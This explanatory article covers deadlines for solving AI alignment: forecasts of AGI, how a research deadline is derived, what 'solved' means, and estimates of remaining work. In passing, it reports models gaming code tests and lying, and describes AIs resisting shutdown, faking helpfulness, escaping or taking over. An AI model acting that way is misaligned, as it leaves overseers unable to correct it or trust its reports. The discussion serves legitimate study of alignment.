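# Deadlines for solving AI alignment: why researchers set different dates, what counts as progress by then, and what a missed date should change

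## What is a deadline for solving alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Many alignment researchers want to solve the problem, or a definite part of it, by a particular year, often 2027 or 2030. This deadline is a target, usually based on an AI timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People often confuse the two.

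Two levels of AI ability appear in nearly all of these forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means an AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where there is room to be better, which excludes games like noughts and crosses that people can already play perfectly.

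The boundaries are blurry, and researchers argue about them. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which interviewed 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, defined human-level AI as a system that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a human. Interviewees often preferred another definition. They also disagreed about how quickly AI would advance after reaching that level. David Krueger found it highly plausible that AI could go from clever but manageable to superhuman and out of control in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. If the transition is as fast as Krueger thought it could be, "before AGI" and "before superintelligence" are practically the same deadline, whereas Cotra's estimate might leave time for a good deal of work between them.

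### Why the solution has to come first

Engineers can normally fix a design after it fails. Early aeroplanes crashed, people studied the wreckage, and later aeroplanes crashed less often. Many alignment researchers doubt that this will work for a sufficiently capable AI, for two reasons.

Today's main training method depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to work on alignment, says that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that rely on their supervision will stop working at about the point where the stakes are highest.

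The other reason is that a failure could leave nobody able to study what went wrong. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals may have an incentive to resist being switched off, misrepresent its motives or escape from the computers that hold it. Carlsmith calls it "loss of control" when this happens on such a scale that AIs acting against their makers' intentions end up in charge and humans are sidelined or dead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds that building superintelligence without knowing how to align or control it ends in an AI takeover. The worry predates the field. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

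Of the 17 researchers in *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, pointed out that when a user types a loose request, a language model usually does what the user had in mind rather than following the words literally. If an AI ever takes over, Turner expects it to be because a human told it to.

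That is real evidence, but it mostly bears on whether models *understand* what people want. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, gave some awkward cases in *Alignment is not solved*, a post of January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a habit of gaming the tests that were supposed to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Presumably neither model was confused about what its users wanted. (Leike's overall message was a hopeful one, that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He just didn't think anyone had solved it.)

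### The flood, the barrier and the mayor's promise

Suppose a river town learns that a great flood is likely in the next ten years. This forecast is a spread of probabilities over years. The town's engineers work out that a barrier has to be standing by autumn 2030, because after that the risk of going without one is more than the town will accept. The mayor has told voters that the barrier will open in 2029.

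Any of these dates can fall before or after the others. The mayor might open a barrier on time that turns out to be too low, or open it two years late without harm because the river didn't flood. If the hydrologists revise their forecast, the engineers should revise their date that same week, but the mayor's promised date stays the same until the mayor announces a new one.

The same kinds of dates appear in AI, sometimes in a single document. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it plausible that the company's systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in areas such as weapons development and AI itself. This is the equivalent of the flood forecast. The company expects to have reached most of its listed safety goals by then, so early 2027 is also a readiness date.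 Each goal has its own public target date.

It is unclear how far those target dates are promises. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous AI, introduced the roadmap when it took effect on February 24, 2026. The blogger Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap contains "public goals" and not "commitments". Anthropic warns that the goals may change, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to carry them out. Leike went further on behalf of his team in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan (2023), saying that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

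A reader who confused the dates given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would be badly misled. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on April 24, 2025, Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He announced a 2027 goal for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. But he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That result is more demanding than the 2027 goal, but the order of the dates still matters, because he set the goal early for fear that powerful AI would arrive before the research matured at its own pace. On April 25, Gülen (2025) put the target in a headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

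Unlike with a flood, people have some control over when powerful AI arrives. Amodei argues that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that goes much further. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. So a field that is running late can try to speed up alignment research or try to delay powerful AI.

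### What a round year is good for

Most of these deadlines are semi-arbitrary. There are reasons for the approximate date, but the exact year is picked for convenience. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. Leike told Filan that the team wanted a goal that was really ambitious, felt achievable, and would still deliver something usable if AI progress turned out to be very fast. Those reasons rule out a deadline of one year or twenty, but they don't favor four years over three or five.

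Leike also said that the date by which a solution was needed might change after the deadline was announced. If AI progress slowed a lot, there might be no model good enough to help with the research, but the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, the team might not have four years and would have to change its plan.

Although the reasons only support a range, people name a single year partly because it is easier to coordinate around than a vague date. Anthropic calls its public goals a "forcing function", meaning a device that makes departments with different managers put the same work first. A date also helps with resources and hiring. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to its four-year goal, and used the same announcement to recruit machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. Researchers whose work is going slowly can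 nearly always argue for one more year, and a deadline written down in advance makes that a bit harder to do quietly.

A deadline given as a year can seem more precise than it is. "By 2027" could mean by 1 January or by 31 December, and some forecasters expect everything to change in less than the twelve months between those dates. A year chosen to create urgency is also very weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

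### What would have to be finished

"Solved" has no agreed meaning in alignment, so people who name the same year may be promising very different things.

The most modest reading of "solving alignment" is that the next generation of AI is safe to use. Leike has argued that nobody knows how to align a vastly smarter system, and that the problem people fundamentally need to solve is the easier one of aligning the next model. Anthropic made roughly this kind of claim about its February 2026 models when it judged its testing and monitoring good enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible. The weakness of this reading is that each new model reopens the question, and passing today's test may be poor evidence of passing the final one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current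 language models are pretty well aligned, which he considered consistent with the problem remaining unsolved.

On a more ambitious reading, the deadline is for building an AI that people can trust to carry on the research. OpenAI's plan centred on building an automated alignment researcher, an AI that does alignment research at about the level of a human researcher, and handing most of the work to it. Leike told Filan that such a system would probably not start with superintelligence. It would first work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, which would then do the same. The plan depends on the first handover being safe. The developers would need to distinguish a system that is trying to help from one that is pretending to until it has a chance to act differently, even though it would produce far more work than they could read. A successful handover would still leave the problem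 of aligning superintelligence unsolved, which is why Leike described the automated researcher as a means and kept the four-year goal for the whole problem.

The third and most demanding reading is that solving alignment means finding a general theory that would cover any superintelligence, however its builders made it. John Wentworth's *The Plan* aims for such a theory. Wentworth wants to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets, because he expects rules of thumb drawn from one kind of neural network to fail on the next kind. He argues by analogy that no reasonable amount of work on a glider's range will get it to the moon. A general theory wouldn't need replacing with each new model, but it may not arrive in time, or may not fit the systems that companies have built.

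Carlsmith has probably defined the word most carefully, and his definition matches none of these exactly. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, gain safe access to the main benefits those agents can provide, and have not lost control along the way. He does not require that the methods work for still stronger AIs, that careful developers can keep pace with reckless ones, or that the safety lasts. By his own account, someone could solve the problem in this sense and humans could still lose control soon afterwards, for instance because a rogue AI was already loose elsewhere. His reason is that anyone who meets this standard has safe superintelligent help with the remaining problems, and if that help can't find a way to go further, people working alone wouldn't have found one either.

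He also distinguishes "solving" the problem from two other ways of not failing. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and *handle* it if they build them but can use them safely only for limited tasks. A deadline for solving alignment therefore applies to just one of several acceptable outcomes.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubts that "solve" is the right word for alignment. When someone asked him whether the field would solve alignment before time ran out, he compared the question to asking whether engineers would solve "the rocket alignment problem" before the first moon launch. The rocket either reaches the moon or doesn't, and that outcome is what matters. There is no separate point at which the problem becomes solved. He suggested that a better question might be what share of the resources under AI control ends up serving human purposes, which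 is a matter of degree.

Researchers who think this way estimate the probability of a bad outcome. In *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris (posting as Buck, 2023) put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10–20% if companies followed the sort of plan he favoured at the time and deployed transformative AI within ten years. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, has written that political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try. On this view, what matters is how low the risk will be in 2030 and whether that is low enough, rather than whether alignment is "solved" by then.

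Shlegeris seems to be right about the first two readings, since "safe to use" and "trustworthy enough to take over the research" both come in degrees. He is less obviously right about the third, because a theorem has either been proved or it hasn't, although how well it fits a real AI is again a matter of degree. Even if the risk is a matter of degree, deployment is a yes-or-no decision that somebody has to make on a particular day. Leike told Filan that the the situation that worried him most was one in which a company has a system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still uneasy, and every week of delay costs a fortune. OpenAI built a similar yes-or-no test into its goal by counting the problem as solved only once it had evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

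The dated goals published by people in the field vary greatly in how clearly they define what is due. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of several of the company's goals and the date it set each one. Wentworth's dated goal is his own estimate of how fast his research would go, which he did not promise anyone he would meet.

| Who | Date set | Date due | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
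| Wentworth, *The Plan* | 2021 | In about five years, so around 2026 | A workable paradigm for the study of agents and alignment: a general roadmap and a set of tools |
| OpenAI | July 5, 2023 | Mid-2027 | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | April 24, 2025 | "By 2027" | Interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model |
| Anthropic | February 19, 2026 | April 1, 2026 | Launch experimental projects on extreme security |
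| Anthropic | February 19, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published constitution |
| Anthropic | February 19, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | An in-house method that finds ways round the model's safety filters at least as well as all outside bounty hunters together |
| Anthropic | October 19, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | Publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies |
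| Anthropic | October 19, 2026 | January 15, 2027 | Publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not |

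## How does a forecast of AI become a deadline for research?

A forecast does not contain a deadline. To get one, a researcher has to add the risk of being late that they are willing to accept, and a lead time, which is the time needed to turn a finished result into something used on a real AI system. (Wentworth allows 18 to 24 months for this.) The calculation then runs backwards from the arrival of the AI:

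1. Take a forecast that gives, for each year, the probability that AI of a stated level will have arrived by then.
2. Choose an acceptable risk of being late.
3. Find the date at which the probability of arrival reaches that risk.
4. Subtract the lead time.

Let F(t) be the probability that the AI has arrived by time t, r the accepted risk, and L the lead time. The deadline is the date D at which F(D + L) = r.

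In an invented example, the AI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2033, and the lead time is two years.

| Accepted risk of being late | Probability of arrival reaches it | Research deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | End of 2028 | End of 2026 |
| 40% | End of 2030 | End of 2028 |
| 50% | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 |

The mid-2032 date assumes that the probability rises evenly between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. So three people could agree on every number in the forecast and on the lead time, and still set deadlines up to three and a half years apart. The person who accepts a 50% risk may have a good reason, since an earlier deadline would rule out slower work that might be better.

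A longer lead time moves every deadline earlier by the same amount. If it took four years to put a result into use, the 20% deadline would have been the end of 2024. A correctly calculated deadline can fall in the past. That level of risk is then no longer achievable, and the researcher has to accept a higher one, find a quicker way to put results into use, or help delay the AI.

The calculation also covers only the risk that AI comes early. It assumes that the research will finish by the deadline, but whether it does depends on how much work remains.

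### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Some of the shortest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

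Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance on the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. A report from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds most. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

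Outsiders will find this hard to judge because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones also describes a consensus within the AI safety community that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the short forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This is a serious objection, but Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it doesn't directly contradict what METR found there.

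A rough model that the AI Futures Project used in August shows why these dates move so easily. It forecasts an "automated coder", an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already let engineers at such companies code at twice their normal speed, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If the doubling time is three and a half months, as the group's corrected reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date is about November 2027. A six-week difference in the doubling time therefore changes the forecast by half a year. The current speed-up is also uncertain, since METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 (which it thought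 was too low), while Anthropic's staff reported 4.

Broader panels give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They responded between April 20 and May 11, 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters had a median of 2047.

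People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because multiplying the median answers to separate questions doesn't always give the median of the combined answers. The percentages happen to match those in the invented example, so a researcher who accepts a 20% risk and needs two years would have until 2037 rather than 2026.

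Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

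| Forecaster | When asked or published | What has to arrive | Forecast | Deadline at 50% risk, with two years' lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Around the end of 2025, for someone at 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | About 2055, after allowing for the 80% |
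| AI Impacts respondents, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts respondents, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines able to automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 | 2096 |

The deadlines in the last column are simple arithmetic, and none of these forecasters proposed them. They would also be earlier for anyone who accepts less than a 50% risk of finishing too late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of the forecast AI arriving by 2047 and a 10% chance of it arriving by 2027. With a two-year lead time, a researcher using that survey would have until 2045 if they accepted a 50% risk, but only until 2025 if they accepted 10%.

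### How far definitions explain the spread

The answers in the last two rows of the table are 56 years apart, though they come from a single survey. The definitions alone don't seem to explain the gap, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap of about 70 years in 2023 and could not say what caused it. One difference between the questions was that respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date for all occupations.

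Grace and her colleagues also found that how they asked the question changed the answers, even when the definition stayed the same. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. A survey median is therefore an unreliable basis for a deadline, even if everyone agrees on what AGI means.

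Differences in definition explain even less of the gap of more than twenty years between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the world's top experts far sooner than the panel expects it to beat a 90th-percentile professional, which is a lower standard. The panel also sets conditions on cost, commercial availability and general agreement, which could account for some years of the difference but probably not decades.

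People also disagree when an event is very clearly defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

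Forecasts differ partly because of who gets asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and those from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts probably surveys too few company researchers, because their employers publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on. But people who believe in a field's potential may also be more likely to join it. Even close colleagues who share their evidence can differ. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, while Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

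The timing of a survey also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans about 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests that the panel expected slower progress than was actually happening, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong for AGI.

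Forecasts can move later as well as earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. With a two-year lead time and a 50% risk, a deadline based on his median would have moved from 2026 to December 2028 in nine months. The November 2026 forecast then made the deadline much earlier. Few research projects could continue if their deadlines were recalculated that often.

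Whichever forecast a researcher uses, it has to be a forecast of the right event. Zvi distinguishes the time until an AI has some ability from the time until AI takes over AI research, and from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. For alignment, the relevant event is the last moment when somebody could still use the result, which may come long before AI has changed the economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being *able* to do 90% of them, so someone who waited for visible changes in the job market could easily start a decade late.

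### Why 2030 keeps coming up

2030 remains one of the most common deadlines, although none of the medians in the table falls in that year. A prominent research plan built around it is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the arrival date of powerful AI as highly uncertain but considers it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030. It defines powerful AI as systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

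The calculation above needs a probability, and "plausible" is not one. The DeepMind researchers instead concluded that the lead time should be short. They wanted an "anytime" approach, with safety measures the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them, so they concentrated on measures that fit easily into the way companies already build AI models. If the lead time is close to zero, a measure that works today is useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2035. But this favours methods that are ready soon over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees, which might not be ready in time. The researchers also left new risks from superintelligence to future work.

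Shah and colleagues' main evidence about 2030 concerns computing power. The amount used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and they relied on an analysis by Sevilla and others of whether that growth could continue. Sevilla's group considered a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At fourfold growth a year, that increase would take about six and a half years, until roughly the end of 2029. Sevilla's group examined electricity, chips, training data and the minimum time a calculation needs to pass through a very large network, and concluded that none was likely to prevent such a run. Companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which they might do if the models built before then earned enough.

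This shows that rapid growth could last until 2030, not that it would produce AGI. The year still matters because growth can't continue at that rate for much longer. The cost of training the leading models had been rising 2.4 times a year. Five more years of this after 2030 would multiply the cost by about 80, from hundreds of billions of dollars to many trillions. If progress depends heavily on computing power, the chance of AGI in any given year might fall during the 2030s, and a field that had got through 2030 safely might have much more time. Alexander expects the shortage of computing power to come sooner, in about 2028, and counts it among the reasons why AGI might take longer than he expects. Astral Codex Ten gives his estimates of the chance of AGI as 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The argument is weaker if AI can speed up AI research enough to make up for the shortage,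 which the AI Futures Project thinks is about to happen.

Part of the appeal of a date like 2030 is probably that a five-year plan or grant starting in 2025 ends then, and that a round number is easy to remember. People also keep a year once they have built something around it. When Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress, his median for an "intelligence explosion" had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and changing it would be annoying. The most likely single year can come well before the median if there is a long tail of later possibilities. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

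80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. That is enough to justify preparing for AGI by 2030, but not to treat 2030 as the year it will come.

### Planning for the years in which the work could matter

So far the calculation has distinguished arrival dates only by whether the research would be finished in time. But a researcher's work might make much more difference if AI arrives in some years than in others. A project that has just begun won't help if AI arrives next month, and if it arrives in 2060, somebody else will probably have found the same result by then. On this view, a researcher should plan for the years in which the work is most likely to change the outcome, even if AI is more likely to arrive in some other year. Card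 players reason similarly when they are losing and play as though the one card that could save them is coming.

Suppose a team's work would lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point if AI arrives by the end of 2028, by 6 points if it arrives in 2029 or 2030, by 4 points if it arrives between 2031 and 2033, and by 1 point if it arrives later. In the invented forecast, the probabilities of these periods are 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. Multiplying each reduction by its probability gives 0.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 points, or 2.6 in total. Nearly half of this expected benefit comes from 2029 and 2030. The period after 2033 contributes only a third as much as those two years, although it is twice as likely. The team should therefore plan mainly for arrival in 2029 or 2030, and with a lead time of two years it needs usable results in 2027 or 2028.

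This calculation can be biased because the researchers have to estimate how much their own work would help. If the team decided that its work would reduce the risk by 6 points after 2033 instead of 1, that period would contribute 2.4 points and become the most important one. Anyone who would enjoy a ten-year project has a motive to believe the higher estimate, and outsiders have no track record to check it against. Researchers can use the same reasoning to justify a string of hopeful assumptions. For example, a plan might matter only if AI develops slowly, companies cooperate and a particular theory is correct. Each assumption might sound reasonable, but if each has an even chance of being true and they are independent, all three hold only one time in eight.

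This objection doesn't refute the argument, because it would be odd to put equal effort into years when one can do nothing. But it does mean researchers should say how likely they think their chosen years are, and keep that forecast separate from their hopes. In the example, the team should still say that AI has only a 20% chance of arriving in 2029 or 2030.

Zvi sets a stricter test. He thinks a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen after 2027, or if it assumes they happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He wants more time because he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. His test is sensible for the field as a whole, or for a company about to build superintelligence. It seems too strict for a single researcher, who can reasonably prepare for 2032 as long as other people are preparing for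 2027.

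## Why do researchers disagree about how much work is left?

Researchers' estimates of how much alignment work is left range from almost none to more than any effort could complete.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of alignment's possible difficulty that many people in the field now use. Its five levels are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Each level has consequences for a deadline, although Olah's scale doesn't include dates.

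| Mark | Work that remains | Consequence for a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Little beyond ordinary product testing | Almost any date is achievable |
| Steam engine | Finding and fixing faults that people can see | Achievable with steady effort, if the failures along the way are survivable |
| Apollo | A huge scientific and engineering effort | Depends on money and hiring, which must start years ahead |
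| P versus NP | At least one idea that nobody has had yet | Nobody can justify a date, and extra people may not help |
| Impossible | None that would succeed | No research deadline helps, so the remaining option is not to build superintelligence |

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) ranks how hard alignment could be on a ten-step scale, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, the training methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, disaster is plausible but a substantial, focused effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and raise the alarm. Anthropic added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If so, even years of well-behaved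 models might not settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

People also read Olah's marks in two ways. "As hard as the steam engine" can mean that alignment needs the same amount of work or the same kind of work. Engineers made steam engines safe partly by learning from the ones that exploded, so if superintelligence allows no second try, the same amount of work might not be enough.

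### Counting person-years

In 2026, Roger Dearnaley, who has followed the field since 2009, tried to estimate the scale of the work in person-years (one person working full time for a year). For steam engines, he counted only people who worked mainly on safety. He couldn't separate safety from the rest of rocketry, so he counted all the work that led up to Apollo. AI models produced most of the figures, using rough assumptions and web research.

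| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | The last 55 years, unfinished | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| AI safety and alignment | 2001 to 2026, unfinished | 3,600–27,000 so far |

Olah's marks are not in order of size. Dearnaley guesses that P versus NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, which is similar to steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. But it is harder than Apollo in that very few people are qualified to work on it and nobody knows which ideas are missing, so a government can't buy a solution as the United States bought a Moon landing.

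Dearnaley then looked at how far the finished projects had got after as much effort as AI safety has had so far. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870. Engineers had safety valves and most of the theory of heat by then, but 75–88% of the work was still to come. It reached 27,000 person-years sometime after 1895, when the work was nearly finished or already done. Rocketry reached 27,000 in about 1954, when an American test missile could fly 200 miles and most informed people would have said that a Moon landing was decades away. Dearnaley thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was after the same effort but more advanced than rocketry was, so he places its difficulty between the two.

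He estimates that the field is about 10% of the way to a solution, or perhaps 20% excluding the slow, detailed work that resembles boiler inspection. Much of his optimism comes from language models. Researchers used to worry about how to write human values as a formula for an AI to maximise. Language models learn about those values from human writing, so nobody needs the formula, although a model that understands what people value may still not care about it. He also thinks researchers now have useful theories of how models learn and represent things, along with standard tests and tools. But he is certain that the field is not 40% done. He expects a long final stretch in which people know what to do but must keep reducing the chance of failure until it is low enough to stake everyone's future on.

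On these numbers, the field is on course to miss Dearnaley's preferred deadline of about five years from now. The number of researchers has been growing by roughly 20% a year, and if that continues, the total work done will be about two and a half times as large by then. That would bring the field from 10% of the work done to 25%, or from 20% to 50% with a lot of AI help on the detailed work. If growth rose to 50% a year, the field would reach 40%, or 80% with that AI help. He concludes that the field should grow more than twice as fast as it is now and, if possible, also get more time.

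Dearnaley's estimate of the total work depends on its weakest number, the share already done. He admits that "10%, maybe 20%" is a gut feeling, and counting person-years can't correct it, because he has no independent estimate of the total. If 3,600 person-years have taken the field 20% of the way, the whole job is 18,000, which is within the range for steam-engine safety. If 27,000 have taken it 10% of the way, the job is 270,000, or fifteen times as much. The count of past work is also uncertain. ChatGPT's estimates were consistently higher than Claude's, and Dearnaley couldn't find a clear reason. Researchers also disagree about which methods will fail on superintelligence, and years spent on those arguably shouldn't count at all.

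### How growth changes the date

An error in the estimated total matters less if the field is growing. Suppose solving alignment takes 100 units of work, and researchers have done 15, including 4 last year. If they keep doing 4 a year, the other 85 will take about 21 years. If their yearly output grows by 30% a year, they will do 5.2 units next year and 6.8 the year after, and will finish in about 7 years. If it doubles every year, they will do 8, then 16, then 32, and finish about halfway through the fourth year.

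If researchers did w units of work last year and multiply their effort by g each year, they do w(g + g² + … + gⁿ) units over the next n years. The last column below shows the results if the problem is actually twice as large, at 200 units.

| Growth in yearly effort | Time to do 85 more units | Time to do 185 more units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 years | 46 years |
| 30% a year | About 7 years | About 9 years |
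| Doubling every year | About 3.5 years | About 4.5 years |

Two people who expect the same rapid growth could disagree by a factor of two about the size of the problem and still set dates only a year or two apart. Their dates would differ more if they disagreed about the growth, even if they agreed about the size.

Rapid growth is hard to sustain, though, because new researchers need training, and the people who could train them have to give up some of their own research time to do it. A lack of interest doesn't seem to be holding the field back. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 for summer 2024, while the field itself grew by only 20–25% a year. Dearnaley blames a shortage of money, but leaders of the field who met at a summit in 2026 broadly agreed that it was short of talent. If the leaders are right,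 extra funding would move the date less than he projects.

### Work that has to be done in order

These calculations all assume that more people can do more of the work at once. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this is wrong for the most important part of the research. He says that part is serial, meaning each step has to follow the one before, so adding people does not shorten it much.

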